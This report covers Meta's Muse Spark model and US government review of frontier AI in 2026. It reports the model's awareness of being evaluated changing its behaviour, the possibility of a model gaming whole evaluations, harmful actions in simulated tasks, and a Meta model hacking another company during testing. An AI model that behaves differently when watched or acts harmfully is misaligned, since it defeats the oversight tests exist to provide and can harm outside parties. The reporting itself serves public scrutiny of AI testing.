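In Meta's own tests, 19.8% of Muse Spark's samples from public benchmarks contained a stated suspicion that it was being evaluated, compared with 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta then checked whether this awareness changed the model's behavior and found evidence that it did in 3 of 20 evaluations. Those three mainly involved outside tests whose materials were public, and none concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision.

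That is fairly reassuring about the chemical and biological results, but Meta counted only suspicions that the model put into words, and a model could have others. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. Muse Spark's awareness of being tested also didn't make it look good everywhere. In one set of simulated tasks that gave the model a chance to act harmfully, it did so 47.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did.

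The gap between public and internal benchmarks is a good argument for government testing. CAISI can draw on classified material, which Apollo and Meta can't use when they write new questions. No developer could have included that material in its training data, so a model should be less likely to recognise the questions.

Meta credits Apollo and Gray Swan by name in its summary of the findings but mentions no government institute. This suggests that neither CAISI nor UK AISI tested Muse Spark before launch, because a company that lists its outside testers would have little reason to leave out the most official one. This evidence is indirect, though, since an institute could have asked Meta not to mention its work.

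Meta was less worried about cyberattacks, rating the risk "moderate or lower" even without special safeguards. This was partly because Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in a benchmark called Cybench, against 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. But on 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The security firm Irregular was running the test. Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Meta was the third major AI company to disclose such a breach, after Anthropic and OpenAI.

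### The executive order of June 2026

Two months after Muse Spark's launch, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies 60 days to create a system for reviewing advanced models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes its two parts as a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework giving the government up to 30 days of access to those models before release. The order states that it must not be read as authorising compulsory licences or approvals.

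Selected companies, which the order calls trusted partners, would also get early access, but accounts differ on when. Gao describes one window of up to 30 days for both the government and the partners, while The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) describes up to 30 days for the government, then access for the partners.

This framework is separate from CAISI's testing agreements, although Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said it would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. The Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security led the design of the classified process. They consulted several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs. A developer could in principle accept the framework or sign an agreement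 with CAISI without doing both.

A model is covered if its skill in cyberattack and defence exceeds a secret threshold. Muse Spark may well have fallen below it. Its Cybench score was modest, and it completed none of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test of hacking. Meta's later models may exceed the threshold, and companies normally sign agreements for models they have yet to build.

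### The last major holdout

Three weeks after the order, the New York Times reported that the administration had been emailing Meta, pressing it to submit its most capable models for review. The newspaper called Meta the only major US developer that had not agreed to do so. The Next Web noted that the account was based on the Times's reporting and that Meta had not publicly confirmed what the emails said.

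The agreements that CAISI announced in May left Meta as the only one of the best-known American developers without one. Calling Meta the only major developer without an agreement depends on who counts as major. Nvidia, the chipmaker, also develops AI models and isn't among the five companies with announced agreements.

Meta replied to the request, "We hope to sign the agreement soon" (quoted in the title of Hale, 2026). It named no date and set no conditions. Its spokesperson Francis Brennan said the company shared the goal of American leadership in "robust and secure frontier AI".

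Meta gave no public reason for the delay. The Next Web speculated that a company spending so heavily on AI would want to protect its newest designs, and that a recent breach, which had put Meta's training secrets at risk, made it harder to decide whom to give access. The first reason doesn't explain much, since OpenAI, Google and the others signed despite having expensive secrets too.

The Next Web also observed that the framework was only weeks old. It was unclear what evaluators would test, how long they would keep a model, or what they could do with their findings. That would be a reasonable ground for waiting to join the new framework, but a weaker one for having had no agreement with CAISI, which had been testing other companies' models since 2024. Meta had reportedly objected to British testing on the grounds that an American company should answer only to American rules, but that objection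 does not apply to an American agency.

The reviews were voluntary, but the government had shown it could act against a developer in other ways. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two most capable models. Anthropic found the order so impractical that it switched both off worldwide. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners that officials approved one by one, according to Gao. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a model as a security risk.

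These cases can support arguments for or against signing. They gave Meta a reason to stay on good terms with officials. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both been working with government testers for almost two years, and that had not protected them, so signing would not have guaranteed Meta control over its own releases.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been finished by its deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Semafor reported that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not seen the details.

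They were due to see them the next day, when officials went through the text with staff from more than ten companies. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) listed Meta among those present, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The text may not have been final, since Gao reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. Meta's attendance shows that it was willing to hear the terms, but not that it accepted them.

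Officials told the companies that the framework would not cover open-weight models for now, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that they were considering extending it to them. The framework therefore did not cover Muse Glimmer, but it did cover any closed Muse model whose hacking capabilities passed the secret threshold.

Meta's own results suggest that the exemption leaves a large gap. Model A, whose weights are already public, matched or beat Muse Spark in two of the three areas of practical help with an attack. This shows that open-weight models can be about as capable in a dangerous field as a closed model that its developer rated "high risk". The tests covered chemistry and biology, whereas the framework's threshold concerns hacking, so they don't show that Model A would have qualified for review.

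Meta had an interest in the exemption. Gao described Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as the industry's open-weight camp, which had argued through a coalition against restricting models too early. No source shows that their lobbying produced the exemption.

### Objections to the secret text

Only participating companies would learn the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that this left other companies, researchers and American allies guessing how the policy would work. Companies outside the meeting might have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. Nolan reported that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start in AI.

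The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not know which companies the framework covered, what criteria evaluators would use or who the trusted partners were. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria and called for public rules set by law. The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

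The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. Muse Spark recognised public benchmarks far more often than private ones, and a developer could train a model to do well on questions it had seen. Publishing exact tests of hacking or weapons knowledge might also help attackers. These reasons apply only to the questions, so the government could still publish how it chooses trusted partners, how long it keeps a model, who receives the results and what happens if a developer disagrees with them. A hesitant company like Meta would also most want to know these terms.

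### What Meta signed afterwards

As of 6 December 2026, there was no known public report that Meta had signed a testing agreement with CAISI. In August, AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* named Meta among the companies taking part in the new review process, but that process is separate from CAISI's agreements. Meta could have signed without an announcement, since the government had become more secretive about CAISI's work. But Meta had publicly said it hoped to sign soon, and it would have benefited from announcing an agreement.

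Meta did sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September, joining Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends), use independent auditors, and have an independent board committee review each company's controls. Zuckerberg explained the plan to reporters, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other", but it included no enforcement mechanism.

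The accord is no substitute for a testing agreement because it relies on outside auditors that the companies hire, whereas CAISI's staff work for the government. Microsoft's position was roughly the reverse of Meta's, since it had an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord.

Meta did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international pledge that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate". Google and the United States did not sign either, so Meta's absence is weak evidence of its attitude to CAISI.

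The September accord set no deadlines. In early December the White House published deadlines that Meta and the other five companies had accepted (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first review by the board committee by then. The deadlines are voluntary, and none sets a date for the auditors to finish their work.
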